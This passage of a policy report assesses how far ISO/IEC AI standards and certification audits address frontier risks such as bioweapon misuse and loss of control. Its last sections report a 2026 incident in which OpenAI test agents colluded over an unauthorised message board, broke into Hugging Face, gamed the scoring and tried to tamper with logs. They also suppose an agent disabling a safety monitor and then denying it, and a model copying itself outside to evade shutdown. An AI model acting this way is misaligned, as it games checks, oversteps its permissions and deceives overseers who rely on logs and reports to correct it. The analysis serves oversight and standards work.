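These mostly concern systems that fail, behave unpredictably or are hard to understand. The list does not include deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, which is the danger in the example. The list is only informative and does not claim to be complete, so it doesn't excuse a developer from looking for other risks. But a team that used it as a checklist could easily miss the biologist's concern.

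### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds to the impact assessment

An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42005 to carry out the assessment that 42001 requires, but it doesn't have to. The published edition (ISO/IEC, 2025) includes a template, a taxonomy of harms and benefits, and an annex on using the two standards together. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), a description of the British edition, the taxonomy covers factors such as fairness, reliability, safety, security and privacy.

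The guidance could make an assessment more thorough, but its definition of misuse may narrow the range of misuse that assessors consider. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". The definition comes from an older guide on product safety, and its notes mention children, elderly people and people with disabilities. It fits careless use better than deliberate misuse by a terrorist who hides their purpose.

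A public chatbot is intended for the general public, and among millions of people a few will predictably want to do harm. Its developer would therefore have a weak argument if it replied that terrorists are not among the intended users. Clause 6.1.4 of 42001 also doesn't tie misuse to intended users, so a certification auditor could still press the developer on biological weapons, even if the developer had used the narrower definition from the draft.

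The draft also allowed organisations to assess only the systems they classify as high-risk, provided that they document how they define high-risk and what triggers an assessment. It recommended reassessing a system before making significant changes, including changes to its intended use or performance, so that the assessment could still affect the release. The published edition has a clause on "establishing thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and impact scales". The draft defined a sensitive use as one that could have a significant adverse impact. Such thresholds can help an organisation decide which uses deserve attention, but 42005 contains only guidance, so it doesn't require developers to set thresholds for capabilities.

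### How 42001 does on the five tests

ISO/IEC 42001 only partly meets the first test, whether a standard makes a developer look for catastrophic hazards. It requires developers to consider how foreseeable misuse could affect society, and a good auditor could use this requirement to reject an assessment that covered only bias, privacy and reliability. But the auditor would have to argue that biological misuse was foreseeable for the specific model, and no clause clearly compels the auditor to reject the assessment.

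ISO/IEC 42001 fails the second test because it does not require thresholds that trigger safeguards or a halt. The developer must set criteria for acceptable risk in advance, but these criteria need not mention capabilities, and managers can accept the risk that remains after treatment.

ISO/IEC 42001 also fails the third test, on rigorous evaluation of capabilities. It rightly requires that risk assessments be able to produce "consistent, valid and comparable results", but a developer can assess the biological risk through discussion alone. If the developer does run an experiment, the standard doesn't require it to draw out the model's full abilities or test a version without safeguards.

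The fourth test concerns loss of control, including in models that a company uses only internally. The standard covers organisations that use AI as well as those that sell it, so it can apply to an internal model. But the company chooses the scope and can leave that model out. The guidance on human oversight mostly concerns people who review or override a system's outputs. The standard does not require developers to investigate whether a model could evade that oversight, so 42001 fails this test too.

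ISO/IEC 42001 also fails the fifth test, on independent checking and incident reporting. It requires internal audits, and certification can add some independent checking through an outside audit of the management system, but neither has to include an independent evaluation of the model. Annex A includes a plan for telling users about incidents and a duty to work out what the organisation must report to others, but the standard does not require reports to the authorities if no law does.

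### What a certification auditor checks

An organisation can follow 42001 without a certificate, or hire an accredited certification body to audit it. The auditors check whether its management system meets the requirements and works in practice. They read policies and risk assessments, interview staff, and look for records showing that people followed the procedures. In the biology example, they would check who assessed the risk, how that person applied the company's criteria, which controls the company chose and who accepted the remaining risk. Dhiman reports that certificates typically last three years, with annual surveillance audits.

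ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for certification bodies (ISO/IEC, 2025). Its rules on conflicts of interest are fairly strict. A certification body cannot consult for its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It also cannot carry out their internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification work.

Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time experience in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI. They also need university-level education or equivalent training, at least 24 hours of relevant audit training, and experience auditing management systems. The audit team as a whole must understand the controls in Annex A, the client's technology, and good practice on trustworthy AI in the client's industry. It must also be able to trace signs of serious incidents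 back to the relevant part of the management system.

These rules should exclude an auditor who knows nothing about AI, but they do not explicitly require anyone on the team to understand biological weapons or be able to evaluate a frontier model. They do require knowledge of industry practice, so a competent auditor of a frontier developer ought to know that its competitors test for dangerous capabilities. Even so, the auditor would find it difficult to treat the absence of such tests as a nonconformity if the developer had documented its reasons for omitting them.

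Auditors may also have limited access to information. Before the audit, the client must report anything that is too confidential or sensitive to show the audit team, which may include source code or raw data. The certification body then decides whether it can adequately audit the management system without that information. If not, the audit can't go ahead until the two sides agree on access. This rule is sensible for auditing management, but a team could adequately audit the developer's procedures without ever running the model.

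Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. It must also identify the version of the statement of applicability on which it is based. Two companies with valid certificates may have chosen quite different controls, so a customer who wants to know what a certificate means should ask for its scope and the statement of applicability.

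A certificate shows that an organisation has a working process for making decisions about AI, but not that an auditor would have made the same decisions. The developer in the example could follow its procedures perfectly, accept the biological risk and release a dangerous model, and still conform to the standard. Another developer could test its model thoroughly and withhold it from release, but fail the audit because it had not documented its internal reviews.

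### Which frontier developers have certificates?

Amazon Web Services announced in November 2024 that it had obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001 for four services. These were Bedrock, through which customers use models from several companies, Q Business, an assistant for companies, and two other services, one that reads documents and one that transcribes speech. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that its AI management system had received accredited certification to the same standard.

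A certificate for Amazon's Bedrock can show that Amazon manages the service in an orderly way. If another company trained the model a customer uses there, the certificate's scope does not include that company's decisions during training.

Anthropic tests its models for biological capabilities, but probably not because of the certificate, since it published its frontier safety framework a few months before ISO and IEC published 42001. The certificate may give customers more confidence that Anthropic follows its procedures, but someone who wants to know how dangerous a particular model is would learn more from the evaluation results.

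### Does certification change what organisations do?

The standard is too new for good long-term evidence on its effects, but there is some evidence from older management system standards. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were more likely to survive than similar companies, and the sales and employment of those that survived grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

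Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005). They compared more than 3,000 American facilities regulated as major pollution sources under the Clean Air Act. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after they controlled for earlier emissions and legal compliance records.

These studies are evidence that certification is more than paperwork. But neither was a randomised experiment, and companies that seek certification may differ from others in ways that matching and statistical controls miss. For example, well-managed companies are probably more likely to apply.

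The findings also transfer poorly to catastrophic risk. A factory can measure its emissions regularly and learn from small failures, but a frontier developer can't wait for biological attacks to find out whether its controls work. The injury results are also a reason for some caution, because a company can have fewer accidents without reducing the total cost of the harm. The facilities in the pollution study already had to comply with the Clean Air Act, so the study is better evidence for adding a management standard to specific legal duties than for replacing those duties with one.

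### What a more demanding audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different outside check. Auditors would use secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. That access could include the model's internals, its training records, decisions about computing power, and interviews with staff.

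They argue that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. Most outside assessments of AI rely on publicly available information and products. When developers allow deeper access, they usually negotiate private contracts, and they can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether its results become public. Financial auditors, by contrast, routinely examine confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can use.

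The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | What it involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | More reliance on information from the company; conclusions mainly about a particular system | The peak of current practice; recommended starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a broader view of its risks | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
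| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and deeper checks than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A 42001 certificate does not fit neatly into this scale. It covers an organisation's processes, which many evaluations of individual models ignore. Brundage and colleagues think this wider view is essential, because harm can come from poor decisions, weak security or a model that the company never releases. But they also want auditors to examine the technical evidence, and to choose their own methods rather than only check the company's. A 42001 auditor does not have to evaluate the model, and mostly checks the company against criteria that the company wrote itself.

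They also want conclusions to expire when their assumptions stop being true. An annual surveillance audit may be frequent enough for responsibilities and internal procedures, which change slowly, but it is too infrequent for a model that gains new abilities through an update a week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits with continuous monitoring and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

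This kind of auditing would be expensive and would need many more qualified auditors than exist. Its proponents also acknowledge that it could become a box-ticking exercise. It would be unreasonable to require it of every business that uses AI, and 42001 is much more practical for most of them. The comparison matters for the few companies whose models could contribute to a catastrophe.

### The case for building on 42001

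Defenders of 42001 can argue that it was never meant to settle which capabilities are too dangerous. In its introduction, ISO and IEC promise only that an organisation which conforms can generate evidence of its "responsibility and accountability". If the model in the example helped someone make a weapon, investigators could use that evidence to find out who assessed the risk, what that person knew and which manager accepted the risk. Managers who expect to sign their names to a decision may also think about it more carefully.

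A management system can also help a company carry out more specific duties. Under Clause 5, top management must commit to meeting applicable requirements. If a law made biological testing compulsory, a developer could use its existing system to assign the work, train the staff, keep the results and correct mistakes. A developer with no such system would probably miss more deadlines and lose more records.

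This is a good reason for a frontier developer to adopt 42001, and perhaps for a regulator to encourage it. But the defence depends on a law, a contract or the developer's own policy setting specific duties. Until one does, the company in the example can document the biologist's warning, have a manager accept the risk, and release the model on schedule without testing it.

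## Can ISO/IEC 23894 handle dangerous capabilities?

ISO/IEC 42001 requires developers to assess their risks, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on how to do it. A careful developer could use this guidance to investigate whether its model helps people make weapons. But 23894 contains only recommendations, so developers can skip the parts they dislike, and auditors have no requirements to check. It therefore fails the five tests as a source of duties. The guidance still matters because companies can use it in the assessments that 42001 requires, and a law or contract could make it compulsory.

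SC 42 based 23894 on ISO 31000, ISO's general guidelines for managing risk in any organisation. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024), a public preview of the identical European edition, follows the clause structure of ISO 31000:2018 and adds advice where the drafters thought AI needed it. Many clauses only refer the reader to ISO 31000.

### How the process would work

In the earlier example, a developer's biologist suspects that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under 23894, the developer would start by examining its context. It should consider trends in AI, the expectations of people outside the company, and "domain-specific guidelines and frameworks related to AI". Frontier safety frameworks plausibly belong in this last category, so a developer that followed the advice would learn that its competitors test for biological capabilities. The developer should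 also keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI, which would include the new model before its release.

The developer then sets its criteria. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under 23894, organisations should decide how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to determine the level of risk, and how to handle combinations and sequences of risks. These questions are relevant to the biology example, but the developer answers them itself. According to ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a preview of ISO 31000, each organisation also establishes the amount and type of risk it may take.

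Next, the developer identifies its risks. The contents page of 23894 lists the parts of this step: assets and their value, sources of risk, potential events and outcomes, controls, and consequences (Standards Australia, 2023). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that, for potential events, the standard recommends evidence such as incident reports on similar systems, usability studies, and interviews with internal and external experts. The biologist is an internal expert, so the suspicion could be raised in one of these interviews. The standard's annex on sources of risk is less helpful because it largely overlaps with the one in 42001.

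In the analysis, the developer estimates how bad the consequences could be and how likely they are. It should also ask how well its controls work and how they might fail. If it relies on a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, for example, it should consider how often a determined user gets past it. But general standards on risk management rarely prescribe a technique, so the developer could estimate the model's usefulness to an attacker through either a controlled experiment or an hour's discussion.

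The next step is risk evaluation, which in ISO's vocabulary means comparing the results of the analysis with the criteria. People who work on AI may misread the term, because they usually use "evaluation" for a test of a model. Under ISO 31000, the developer could then do nothing more, keep its existing controls, study the risk further or treat it.

Treating a risk can mean removing its source, making the harm less likely or limiting the damage. ISO 31000 also counts measures that don't reduce harm, such as transferring the risk to someone else. A developer that bought insurance against lawsuits over a biological attack would have treated a risk to itself, but the attack would be just as likely and just as deadly.

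Finally, the developer monitors the risk and records its decisions. ISO/IEC 23894 advises developers to track further uses of their systems and watch for unknown risks. This is useful for frontier AI because users sometimes discover abilities that the developer missed.

### Whose harm counts as a risk?

The insurance example works because ISO/IEC 23894 adopts ISO 31000's definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so the possibility that a product sells better than expected is a risk, as is the possibility that it explodes. A consequence is an outcome that affects objectives, and in practice these are the objectives of the organisation doing the assessment.

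Safety standards define risk differently, as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. ISO 14971, the standard on risk management for medical devices, uses this definition. So do ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to write safety into standards, and the CEN-CENELEC draft on AI risk management.

The choice can change a decision when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer worth $50 billion can release a model now or spend $20 million on safeguards first. The safeguards would eliminate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model leads to an attack costing society $1 trillion.

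The attack would bankrupt the developer, which can lose at most the $50 billion it is worth. Its expected loss is therefore $5 million, and if its only objective is financial, the safeguards cost more than they save it. But the expected harm to society is $100 million, five times the cost of the safeguards. The developer and an outside safety engineer could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether the safeguards are worthwhile.

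ISO 31000 does not limit a company to financial objectives. If a developer adopted the objective of never contributing to mass deaths, the two definitions would lead to much the same analysis. ISO/IEC 23894 also warns that the people an AI system affects "can extend to other parts of a society", and recommends that companies consider effects on safety, security and human rights. It acknowledges in a note that standards define risk in different ways and that this often causes confusion.

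So the definition requires a developer to consider outsiders but lets the developer decide how much they count. The safety definition is a better starting point for catastrophic risk. *Open Problems* reaches a similar conclusion. It keeps the overall structure of ISO 31000 and 23894 but gives priority to Guide 51 for the content, because Guide 51 is meant for settings where protecting human life is the main objective.

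ISO is now revising ISO 31000. The comment period on a committee draft of the third edition had closed by March 2026, according to ISO's catalogue entry for the draft, *Risk management*. If the new edition changes the definition, SC 42 would still have to revise 23894, because 23894 cites the 2018 edition by date.

### What standards and safety frameworks can learn from each other

The 2025 study by Ziosi and colleagues, led from the University of Oxford, shows what frontier developers could gain from standards like 23894. The researchers compared ISO 31000, 23894 and several safety standards with the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They chose these five frameworks because they were among the most established, though not necessarily the best.

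| Step | What the standards add | What the frameworks add |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Reasons for choosing them, and a link to likelihood and severity | Capability thresholds tied to safeguards and decisions |
| Identification | A systematic search, with attention to the limits of what people know | Named catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons |
| Analysis | Several techniques, leading to an estimate of likelihood and severity | Triggers for deeper tests of a model |
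| Treatment | A justified plan, and a check on the risk that remains | Measures specific to AI, such as misuse filters and staged release |
| Outside involvement | Consultation with the people affected | Testing by third parties and, in some frameworks, incident reporting |

The frameworks' biggest weakness is that most don't explain why their thresholds are set where they are. Anthropic, which gives one of the clearer explanations, says it loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The frameworks also rarely connect thresholds to the probability or severity of harm, so a reader can't tell whether a company's top tier for cyberattacks represents as much danger as its top tier for biology.

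The standards give developers little guidance on how to respond to signs of a dangerous capability. Microsoft first looks for early signs of a high-risk capability and runs a deeper assessment if it finds them. Meta uses its thresholds to decide whether to stop development, withhold the model or release it. General risk standards rarely contain such triggers, and ISO 31000, 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address reporting serious incidents. ISO also reviews its standards only every five years, so they are slow to change.

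In the biology example, a company with a good framework would have the model tested because biological weapons are on its list. The standards would prompt different questions, such as how the company arrived at that list and what a worrying test result implies about the chance of an attack. The company should be able to answer both.

The comparison is somewhat generous to the standards. It sometimes uses "require" or "prescribe" for steps that ISO 31000 and 23894 only recommend. Recommending that criteria be justified is also much easier than justifying one for a technology with so little history. The comparison may also understate companies' work, since it covers only published documents and, as it acknowledges, companies may do more in private.

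### What a numerical threshold looks like

Aviation has a threshold that expresses risk directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to less than one per billion flight hours. At exactly that limit, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average.

This criterion specifies an outcome, a unit of exposure and a maximum rate. The regulator sets it, so an aircraft maker can't relax it to meet a launch date. The British nuclear industry instead treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

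A capability threshold is a different sort of criterion. It might specify that a model gives meaningful help to people with basic laboratory training, but it does not measure how many of them would try to build a weapon or how often they would succeed. In *Open Problems*, Ziosi and colleagues describe such thresholds as a proxy for risk that can neglect outside factors, including the number of attackers and their aims.

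SC 42 would be wrong to respond by copying the aviation number. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight hour, since one determined person could do more harm in an afternoon than millions of ordinary users do in a year. Attackers also change their methods when a safeguard stops them. There is no record of AI-assisted catastrophes from which to estimate a rate, so a precise figure would mostly be a guess.

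Capability thresholds are therefore a reasonable substitute for now, provided that developers explain how the thresholds relate to harm. This is also why the second of the five tests doesn't require a number. A developer following 23894 could adopt a capability threshold, a numerical limit or neither.

### How a risk matrix can hide a catastrophe

Companies often rank their risks with a matrix, one of the methods in IEC 31010, a standard on techniques for assessing risk. In a five-by-five matrix, the company scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity. It may then multiply the two scores and deal first with the risks with the highest results.

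In an example with invented numbers, a developer gives the top severity score to any event that would cost more than $10 million, and the lowest likelihood score to any event it expects less often than once in a thousand years.

| | Short outage of the chatbot | Mass-casualty attack with the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| How often | 10 times a year | Once in 2,000 years |
| Cost each time | $50,000 | $100 billion |
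| Likelihood score | 5 | 1 |
| Severity score | 2 | 5 |
| Total score | 10 | 5 |
| Average cost per year | $500,000 | $50 million |

The outage scores twice as high as the attack, although the attack costs a hundred times as much per year on average. One reason is that the scores are ranks, so a 5 for severity isn't two and a half times as bad as a 2. Another is that the top category has no upper limit, so a $20 million lawsuit gets the same score as a disaster that costs $100 billion.

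ISO/IEC 23894 allows this matrix but does not prescribe it. The European Code of Practice also accepts a matrix as one way of expressing systemic risk. Allowing a matrix matters less than whether the guidance would help the developer notice the problem.

ISO/IEC 23894 gives a careful developer plenty of opportunities to handle dangerous capabilities. When setting criteria, the developer could decide that every risk with a severity of 5 goes to top management, whatever its total score. It could also add levels to the severity scale, so that a lawsuit and a massacre no longer rank equally. Following the standard's advice on sequences of risks, it could break an attack into steps: someone gets access to the model, the model gives correct instructions, and the person carries them out in a laboratory. The developer would then see which steps it had never studied.

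The likelihood score deserves the most suspicion. The developer may have chosen "once in 2,000 years" because nobody has yet seen such an attack, even though the figure looks like a finding. ISO 31000 advises organisations to account explicitly for the limits of their information, and it lists further analysis as an option after risk evaluation. A careful developer would use that option to test the model before release.

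But a developer could also fix the outages, leave the attack at the bottom of the list and truthfully say that it had used 23894. The standard makes good risk management easier for people who already want to do it. It gives the biologist some respectable arguments for a test, but a manager could refuse the test without breaking any rule in the standard.

### Which problems would remain?

Even a developer that followed all this advice would face questions that experts have not answered. *Open Problems* examines each stage of risk management and sorts the difficulties into three types: those where scientists disagree or don't know enough, those where traditional methods don't fit frontier AI, and those where people have failed to apply methods that are already accepted. The paper describes existing AI standards, including 23894 and 42001, as mainly addressing narrow systems, which are built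 for a specific purpose.

Narrow systems are easier to assess because their purpose limits what can go wrong. A tool that reads X-rays has known users, a known task and a fairly short list of plausible failures. A frontier model may have millions of users with different aims, and other companies may adapt it or connect it to tools its developer never considered. According to the paper, traditional methods are poorly suited to determining where one company's responsibility ends. The paper attributes the neglect of foreseeable misuse to a failure to apply existing standards, which already recommend considering it.

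Some older engineering techniques for finding hazards could help. In a fishbone analysis, engineers start from a disaster and work backwards to its possible causes. A developer could start from a deliberate outbreak and ask what help the attacker would have needed at each stage. This method suits dangers with no precedent, but it works poorly when causes interact in complicated ways, as in a race between companies.

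Safeguards raise another difficulty. Guide 51 ranks inherently safe design as the most dependable way to reduce risk, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of safe design may be removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns how to make a weapon.

There is some evidence that filtering training data can keep a model from learning complex scientific knowledge, though it seems to work less well against simple tendencies such as offensive language. It is also expensive and imperfect. Developers can instead try to make a finished model "unlearn" a dangerous ability, but users can often bring the ability back through clever prompts or further training. An assessor who treated unlearning as equal to safe design would therefore be too optimistic. According to *Open Problems*, there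 is no consensus yet on how to make such measures last.

It is also unclear how to combine different risks into a single decision. Traditional methods sometimes accept one risk if the company has reduced another by at least as much. This can make sense for two similar hazards in a factory, but few people would accept a greater chance of a biological attack because the model had become less likely to leak personal data. The paper leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For catastrophic risks it should, since otherwise a developer could compensate for crossing a threshold with improvements that do nothing for the potential victims.

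These gaps are a reason to be patient with SC 42, because a committee can't standardise knowledge that nobody has. But they don't justify leaving out duties that developers could already carry out. For example, the biologist's employer can test its model today, even though experts disagree about how to turn the result into a probability.

### Adapting 23894 to general-purpose models

Researchers connected with the University of California, Berkeley, have already adapted ISO/IEC 23894 to handle dangerous capabilities. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett et al., 2025) builds on both 23894 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The standard and the framework fit together fairly easily, and NIST has published a document showing which parts of each correspond.

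The Berkeley profile is mainly for developers of the most advanced models. It advises them to identify foreseeable misuse, including help with weapons, and to consider whether a model could have catastrophic effects. It also recommends that they use red teaming to find dangerous capabilities, set limits on unacceptable risk, and check those limits before major decisions to proceed. The profile is voluntary and has no official status at ISO or IEC, but it is good evidence that the process in 23894 can handle dangerous capabilities once someone adds the missing content.

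SC 42 has recognised part of the gap. In October 2024, it circulated a proposal for a new technical specification, *Information technology -- Artificial Intelligence -- Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024). The proposal warns that easy access to knowledge could help malicious users harm society "without specialized training", and gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge and malware as examples. It also says that 23894 lacks sources of risk specific to generative AI, and gives too little detail on possible consequences and what to consider when estimating their likelihood.

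National bodies had until 22 January 2025 to vote on the proposal, numbered TS 25568. SC 42's catalogue listed the project under that number in June 2026, so it went ahead. The proposal's target publication date was January 2027.

This is the clearest sign so far that SC 42 is willing to discuss weapons. But the weapons example comes from the proposal's justification, and the committee could leave it out of the finished text. The same sentence adds that easy access to knowledge makes research more productive, which one would expect from people who define risk as something that can be good or bad.

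The proposed scope is also modest. It covers objectives, sources of risk, the people who face those risks, and guidance on analysis, treatment and controls, but does not mention capability thresholds or conditions for halting a release. Although a technical specification can contain requirements, SC 42 proposed this one as guidance. If the committee keeps the weapons example, developers who read the specification will find it harder to overlook the danger, but they will still be free to release a model without testing it.

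## Do the standards address loss of control?

SC 42 has written more about loss of control than about dangerous capabilities. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can intervene in an AI system, ISO/IEC 42105 covers the people who oversee it, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the TS 22440 drafts cover safety equipment that limits what the system can do. These documents help when a system breaks or its operators stop paying attention, but they help much less when a system works around its operators, as some of OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

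The weakness comes from four assumptions about the system:

- It has a defined purpose, so people can tell when it goes wrong.
- People can observe what state it is in.
- An override works when someone uses it.
- The system does not act against the override.

### What TS 8200 means by control

ISO and IEC published their technical specification, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, in April 2024. The free preview contains the definitions and the basic concept, but the requirements are in Clause 7.2, which is in the paid part.

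Control here has its engineering meaning, in which a controller compares a system's output with the expected output and corrects any difference. The controller is an authorised human "or another external agent", so it could be a second AI system. The controller acts through control points, such as a switch or a function that receives commands.

Transfer of control is a change in who holds the control points. Suppose mud covers the sensors of a driverless bus and a remote operator has to take over. The software releases the steering and brakes (the specification calls this disengagement), and the operator takes them (engagement). For a moment it may be unclear who is driving, so the specification has a clause on uncertainty during the transfer. Another clause covers the cost of control, since stopping the bus in a tunnel could create a new danger.

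A system is controllable if it shows its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it, and if it accepts and carries out instructions that change that state. The specification recommends that each state last long enough to test and that qualified people be able to observe it, for example through logs. It also counts uncertain states as unsafe.

The first three assumptions are therefore in the specification. A controller needs an expected output to compare with, people must be able to observe the system, and the system must obey them. The specification treats the last two as conditions that designers have to achieve, so it does not claim that every AI system is controllable. But the idea of an expected output fits a bus better than an agent asked to speed up a slow program, because the agent could reasonably do hundreds of different things.

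The standard seems to assume that the system doesn't resist control, but this is inferred from the preview, which doesn't mention resistance. The closest concept in the preview is the "out of control state", in which a system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". The listed causes are communication interruption, "system defection" (probably meaning a defect), resource limitation and security. The list is open, so a developer could add deliberate evasion, but the definition still concerns a system that is unable to obey. It could therefore miss a model that had copied itself to an outside server, because the original could obey a stop command while the copy kept running.

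Clause 9 covers checks on whether control works, including functional tests. But testing an override on a cooperative system doesn't show that it would work on a system that was trying to avoid being overridden.

TS 8200 partly meets the fourth of the five tests, on loss of control. It applies to organisations that develop or use AI, throughout a system's life cycle, so it can cover a model that a company never releases. It also explicitly covers systems that stop responding. At least in the preview, it does not require developers to consider whether a model might evade them.

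### What 42105 would expect of overseers

SC 42 agreed in April 2023 to hold a vote on starting a standard on human oversight. National bodies began voting on the Draft International Standard on 24 November 2025, and it has since become a final draft. According to its catalogue entry, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft "extends ISO/IEC TS 8200" and gives guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems. Because it gives guidance, organisations that adopt it could decline its recommendations.

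The entry doesn't list the duties of overseers, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act suggests what they might be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) expected the article to inform the standards then in development, including 42105. Under Article 14, overseers should understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its outputs correctly, and watch for their own tendency to trust it too much. They should also be able to disregard or override an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

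These are good rules for a doctor who uses software to read X-rays. The doctor sees one image at a time, knows what the software is for, and can reject its answer. The software cannot hide the image or disable the button.

The rules are harder to apply to a large group of agents. If an overseer needed ten minutes a day to read one agent's work, reading the work of 1,200 agents would take 200 hours a day, or 25 people working full time. In practice, companies would use software to choose what the overseers see. The overseers would then depend on that software as much as on their own judgement, and they couldn't override an action that it never showed them.

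For 42105, all four assumptions are inferences. Monitoring is useful only if people can observe the system and recognise a bad output, and human control requires that intervening has an effect. The final text may deal with systems that resist oversight, but neither its title nor its scope mentions them.

### How a simple safety device can limit an AI system

Functional safety can limit an AI system even if no one understands how the system works. When SC 42 approved the project that became TR 5469, ISO/IEC JTC 1 recorded three uses for the report: AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing safety functions, and safety functions without AI that protect people from equipment an AI system controls. The third use is the most relevant to loss of control.

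Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a chemical reactor to save energy. Engineers add a conventional switch that has its own temperature sensor and cuts the power at 180 °C. They don't need to know why the AI system might overheat the reactor, because the switch works whatever the reason.

They can also estimate how much safety the switch adds. In an invented example, the AI system would overheat the reactor once a year, and the switch fails once in every 1,000 times it should act. If the two failures are independent, an accident happens once in 1,000 years on average. But if the AI system can disable the switch, and does so half the times before it overheats the reactor, an accident happens about once every two years, even though the switch itself is as reliable as before.

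Engineers already look for events that could defeat both layers at once, such as a power cut. They can usually keep an AI controller away from a switch by not connecting the two. So the approach suits industrial equipment, where there are a few known dangers that sensors can measure, and turning off the power usually makes things safer.

A general-purpose agent has no equivalent of the 180 °C limit, because the same action, such as sending a file, could be routine work or theft. Turning the agent off doesn't undo what it has already sent. Some simple limits do carry over. A company can deny an agent internet access, restrict its permissions, or keep the power to shut down the computers it runs on. These limits don't require anyone to judge the agent's intentions, but they make it less useful.

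TR 5469 contains no requirements. SC 42 is drafting TS 22440 with the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, the main general standard on functional safety. The first of its three parts is for requirements, but all three are unfinished. Even a strict final text would probably apply most naturally to machines and control systems, and a developer could reasonably argue that a research model that controls no equipment is outside its scope.

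| Assumption | TS 8200 | 42105 | TR 5469 and TS 22440 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purpose is defined | Stated: control needs an "expected output" | Inferred | Inferred: safety functions protect against specific dangers |
| People can observe the state | Stated, as a condition | Inferred | Inferred: the device has to detect the danger |
| The override works | Stated, as a condition | Inferred | Stated: functional safety depends on "correct functioning" |
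| The system does not resist | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred |

The entry on correct functioning comes from IEC 61508's definition of functional safety, which TS 8200 repeats.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, had used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, partly by trying to tamper with logs.

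About 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to METR's August report. OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. METR concluded they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored.

The investigation's three members worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted under the same title. They focused mostly on the week that OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. They wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had not removed anything important to their conclusions. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did but weaker evidence of why they did it.

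The first assumption held formally, because the test had a clear purpose, but the agents pursued a high score in ways the testers did not intend. The second assumption held less well, because the attack depended on cooperation that someone watching a single sandbox could easily have missed. The incident provides little evidence about whether a stop command would have worked, since someone has to notice a problem before using one. The attempts to change the logs are the clearest breach of the fourth assumption, because people rely on logs to decide whether to intervene.

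The requirement most likely to have made a difference is in Clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001, which obliges an organisation to verify that its risk treatments are effective. If a developer had included its internal tests in its management system and listed the sandboxes as a risk treatment, it would have had to check that they isolated the agents. But the developer would have chosen how to check, and could have used a method that assumed the agents would stay in the sandboxes.

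TS 8200's recommendation on observable states could also have helped if the testers had treated all 1,200 agents as one system, which would have given them a reason to look for messages between agents. A team that carefully applied the recommendation to one agent at a time could still have missed the board. TR 5469 would have added little, because the sandboxes were already meant to provide the sort of simple limit it describes.

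### When an agent changes its own monitoring

Even without attacking anyone, an agent could also keep its overseers from seeing what it does. For example, an agent asked to make a company's program run faster might turn off a safety monitor because it slows the program down, then deny doing so when a manager asks.

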